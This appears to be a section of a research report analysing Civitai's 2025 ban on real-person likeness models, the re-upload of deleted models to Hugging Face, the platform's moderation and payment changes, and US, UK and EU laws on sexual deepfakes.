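In the same week, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, banned "any depiction of a real person, regardless of context or rating". It makes no exception for public figures or for pictures suitable for children, and it covers fan art of a film character with the actor's face, such as Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. The original rule had allowed likeness models as long as nobody posted sexual results, but the new one removed the models themselves.

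In its announcement, Civitai referred to removing "models and images". Likeness LoRAs for video are models, so the ban covered them. A posted clip of a real person also counts as a depiction, although the announcement never mentions video. The ban also removed likeness LoRAs from the on-site generator, which draws them from the library. But the announcement does not mention image-to-video, which needs no likeness model. In a later account of its moderation, Civitai listed software for detecting celebrities and other real people but did not say whether the software examines video.

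Civitai gave commercial and legal reasons for the ban. Specialist payment partners would not continue talks until Civitai made the change, which it had to complete that week. It also cited the Take It Down Act, a US law on non-consensual sexual images that President Trump had just signed, and the deepfake provisions of the EU's AI Act. The commercial reason explains the ban better. The US law concerns sexual images and video of identifiable people, and the EU provisions at the time were mainly about labelling deepfakes. Neither required a website to delete a LoRA or a harmless picture of a real person such as Harrison Ford. Wagner and Cetinić note that Civitai presented the ban mainly as compliance, not as a response to the ethical problem.

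The company said it was working with industry partners on ways to verify consent, which might allow likeness models to return. This would have helped actors and people who wanted models of themselves. No such system appears in the changelogs that Releasebot collected from mid-August to late November 2026. The closest measure in them applies to MiniMax H3, by then the default video model in Civitai's generator. Users who train a LoRA for that model must confirm, before they first publish it, that they had the right to train and share it. This check relies on the uploader's word and does not involve the person depicted.

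### What disappeared and what came back

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 likeness models under the ban, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which used data from Wagner and Cetinić. The two researchers had counted 33,804 likeness add-ons in January 2025. Later uploads explain part of the difference but probably not all of it, because the earlier total took more than two years to build up. The larger figure may also include models that weren't labeled as likenesses in January.

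Users had started copying files earlier in May, when Civitai first indicated that payment companies would force changes. They uploaded more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, about a tenth of those deleted, and were still adding more when 404 Media published its report. They gave the files generic names, so a search for a celebrity would not find them. Hugging Face prohibited sexual content made without consent but had no explicit rule against likeness models. Kamachee and colleagues cite reporting that some models stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

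A site can find exact copies of a deleted model even if they have generic names. Software can compute a hash from each file, a short code that is the same for every identical copy. Wagner and Cetinić had the hashes of the deleted models, and Hugging Face could have checked its own files against them. Civitai has used a similar check to protect its creators since October 2026, refusing any model file that is already live on another creator's page. Neither check would detect a newly trained model of the same person.

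These counts cover image models. 404 Media describes the re-uploaded files as image generators, and Wagner and Cetinić studied text-to-image models. No comparable count exists for video. Anderson found only 22 celebrity files for HunyuanVideo in January 2025, so video was probably a small part of the 50,000. The ban's timing may have mattered more than the number of video files it removed. It came three months after Wan's release, before Civitai could build up a public collection of video likenesses as large as its image collection.

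But the ban left most sexual LoRAs in place, and users could still train their own likeness files to use with them. 404 Media pointed out that automated systems would not recognize a model of someone who isn't well known. Such people were already targets. In 2023, soon after Civitai introduced bounties, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* described one for a private person with no significant public presence online.

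Civitai also enforced its rules poorly on old bounties, even where violations should have been easy to recognize. Ghosh and colleagues found that requests for real people, including sexual ones, were still on the site when they wrote their 2026 paper, although Civitai had banned such bounties in 2024. Their data stop before the site-wide ban, so they can't show how many requests remained after it. An expired request does less harm than a downloadable file. But many of these pages named a celebrity, so the fact that they remained suggests that Civitai did not search its old pages thoroughly.

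The same study suggests that Civitai is better at judging how sexual a picture is than at identifying the person in it. Civitai rated 43% of the bounties as mature, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 31% of those with pictures for sexual or violent content, so Civitai was the stricter of the two. The researchers propose looking at users' behaviour as well as their content. The most active fifth of deepfake requesters posted 56% of the requests, so moderators could prioritise repeat requesters.

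### Whether removal still helps

Kamachee and colleagues argue that many people who make sexual deepfakes are casual users, often teenagers, who will give up if the tools are hard enough to find. Deleting files from Civitai may therefore help even if thousands of people already have them. This is their reply to what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that deletion is pointless because the files' makers can upload them elsewhere and a strict site may lose its users to a lax one.

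Their main evidence comes from online piracy. They cite Smith (2023), who concluded that legal sales rose by 11–14% when search engines removed links to pirated copies, even though the copies stayed online. They also cite research by Danaher and colleagues in which people turned to legal sources after search engines ranked piracy sites lower.

The comparison with film piracy supports the general point that inconvenience changes behaviour, but it can't show how large the effect is for deepfakes. Someone who can't find a pirated film can buy the same film, whereas there is no legal way to get sexual video of a classmate. Some people who want such video may try harder to get it, and others may settle for sexual video of an invented person, which Civitai permits, but nobody has measured how many do either.

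Events after the ban give some support to both sides. The archivists saved thousands of models within weeks, but one told 404 Media that many thousands more could not be backed up. Moving to a competitor also became harder. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that Tensor.Art, a similar site, restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same financial pressure.

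The strongest evidence that friction limits deepfakes may come from xAI's Grok, which let users edit photographs of people directly on the social network X, with nothing to download or install. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate that Grok was producing 7,751 sexualized images an hour at one point in January 2026. These were still images, and because they came from a closed model, removing files from Civitai would not have prevented any of them. But the episode shows how much people will make when it takes only a few seconds. Deleting likeness LoRAs is therefore worthwhile, and checking photographs uploaded to Civitai's own generator is probably worth more.

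### Complaints from users and creators

Some of the people who lost files had made them for purposes other than pornography. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media acknowledged that people might want them for satire. Fan artists lost models of film characters because actors had played those characters. Civitai had defended the value of likeness models and admitted that creators would find the ban frustrating. Creators had already lost the income from these models in April, and in May they got only a short period to retrieve the files.

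Some of this was a real loss. But a narrower ban would have needed the consent checks that the company had not built.

Users have a better case against the payment companies' role. Civitai says the processors asked in January for the removal of all mature content, rather than for better moderation. Most of that content was presumably legal and didn't show real people. Users can't vote out a payment processor or appeal its decision. The processors' role also gave Civitai a reason to act on whatever worried them most, even if other content did more harm.

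Civitai also handled removals poorly. Until August 2026, it told people in removal notices that they had violated the terms of service but didn't name the rule, even when a moderator had recorded it. Civitai then began including the reason, and in October it added an appeal form that owners can reach directly from a removed model.

### Separate currencies and separate sites

In October 2025 Civitai resumed card payments for non-mature content. It turned Civitai Green, previously a filtered view of the main site, into a separate service with its own currency, Green Buzz, which users could buy by card. On the main site, generating mature content now required Yellow Buzz, and users could no longer use the Blue Buzz they earn for free. Civitai said this would also deter people who used free Buzz to test harmful requests against its safety systems.

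The currency rule applied to all generation, including video, but at first it did not cover training. Civitai classed training as "SFW infrastructure work", so a user could spend free Buzz to train a sexual LoRA but not to make a sexual clip with it. By October 2026 Civitai had narrowed this exception, and users without a paid membership had to spend Yellow Buzz to train on mature pictures.

In April 2026, Civitai moved mature content to civitai.red and kept its main address, civitai.com, for non-mature content, according to Tech Tactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Sogni, a competitor, says in *The creator-first Civitai alternative* that civitai.red has the full catalogue and accepts only cryptocurrency.

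The two sites share model files and download counts, but since November 2026 creators have been able to give a model a different title, description and cover picture on each site. Civitai checks the civitai.com version of the page for mature content. This keeps explicit pictures away from visitors to that site, but it has the same loophole as the original likeness rule.

Civitai applies stricter rules to on-site generation, blocking mature jobs on civitai.com and giving finished videos a maturity rating. In October 2026 it fixed a fault that had left some clips from Vidu, Kling, Veo 3 and Grok waiting indefinitely for a rating. The changelogs list no separate rule for mature image-to-video. The general rules presumably apply on civitai.red, so sexual video would be allowed there unless it shows a real person.

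Developers' licenses also limit sexual content on Civitai. In July 2025 Stability AI prohibited sexually explicit uses of its models, and Civitai announced in *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would remove Stability AI's core models from its on-site generator. Civitai now marks base models with such licenses as "SFW only" on civitai.red. These licenses do little to stop a person using a model at home, but they can bind a company that sells generation. If Alibaba or Tencent prohibited sexual uses of their video models and enforced the terms, Civitai would probably have to comply in the same way.

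In September 2026 Civitai changed the terms of civitai.red to drop the April 2025 ban on sexual content showing people in a mind-altered state, but kept the bans on incest, non-consent and drugs in sexual content. In November it opened a service where users can hire creators to make things such as LoRAs, and Civitai holds the buyer's Buzz until delivery. People may use the service to request likeness models, so Civitai will have to police it better than it did the bounties.

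The company also plans software that would let others run their own Civitai communities under their own rules. Its bans would then protect people only on sites whose operators kept those bans.

### What the law requires

The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours, as CaraComp's *Deepfake Nudes* (2026) explains. The 48 hours start when the person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends a valid request. This requirement took effect in May 2026, a year after the law passed. It covers video as well as still images, so it applies to a sexual clip on a Civitai page. It does not cover a likeness LoRA, which is a tool rather than a depiction, and it does little about clips that users keep to themselves.

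A few laws apply to the companies that supply the technology used to make deepfakes. Kamachee and colleagues cite an Arkansas law of April 2025 that lets the state's attorney general sue the provider or developer of image-generation technology used to make a deepfake if the company lacked reasonable safeguards. Such a law gives a company reason to check jobs before running them, whereas a removal duty applies only after publication.

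People in Britain lost access to the whole site in 2025, the year age checks under the Online Safety Act took effect. A national block covers the library, posted clips and the generator, but not files people have already downloaded. Wagner and Cetinić see the block as an example of regulators stepping in when a platform fails to regulate itself.

The EU's ban on AI "nudification" apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It probably does not apply directly to a model library, because the AI Act's prohibitions concern AI systems and, under recital 97, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. On that reading, a downloadable LoRA is not a system. Civitai's on-site generator is a system, so the ban could apply to it if people in the EU can use it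 to undress someone. The ban could also cover an app that another company builds from Civitai's files.

*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3% had any moderation. If regulators apply the ban only to working services, it may not cover a downloadable tool of this kind until somebody puts it online for others to use.
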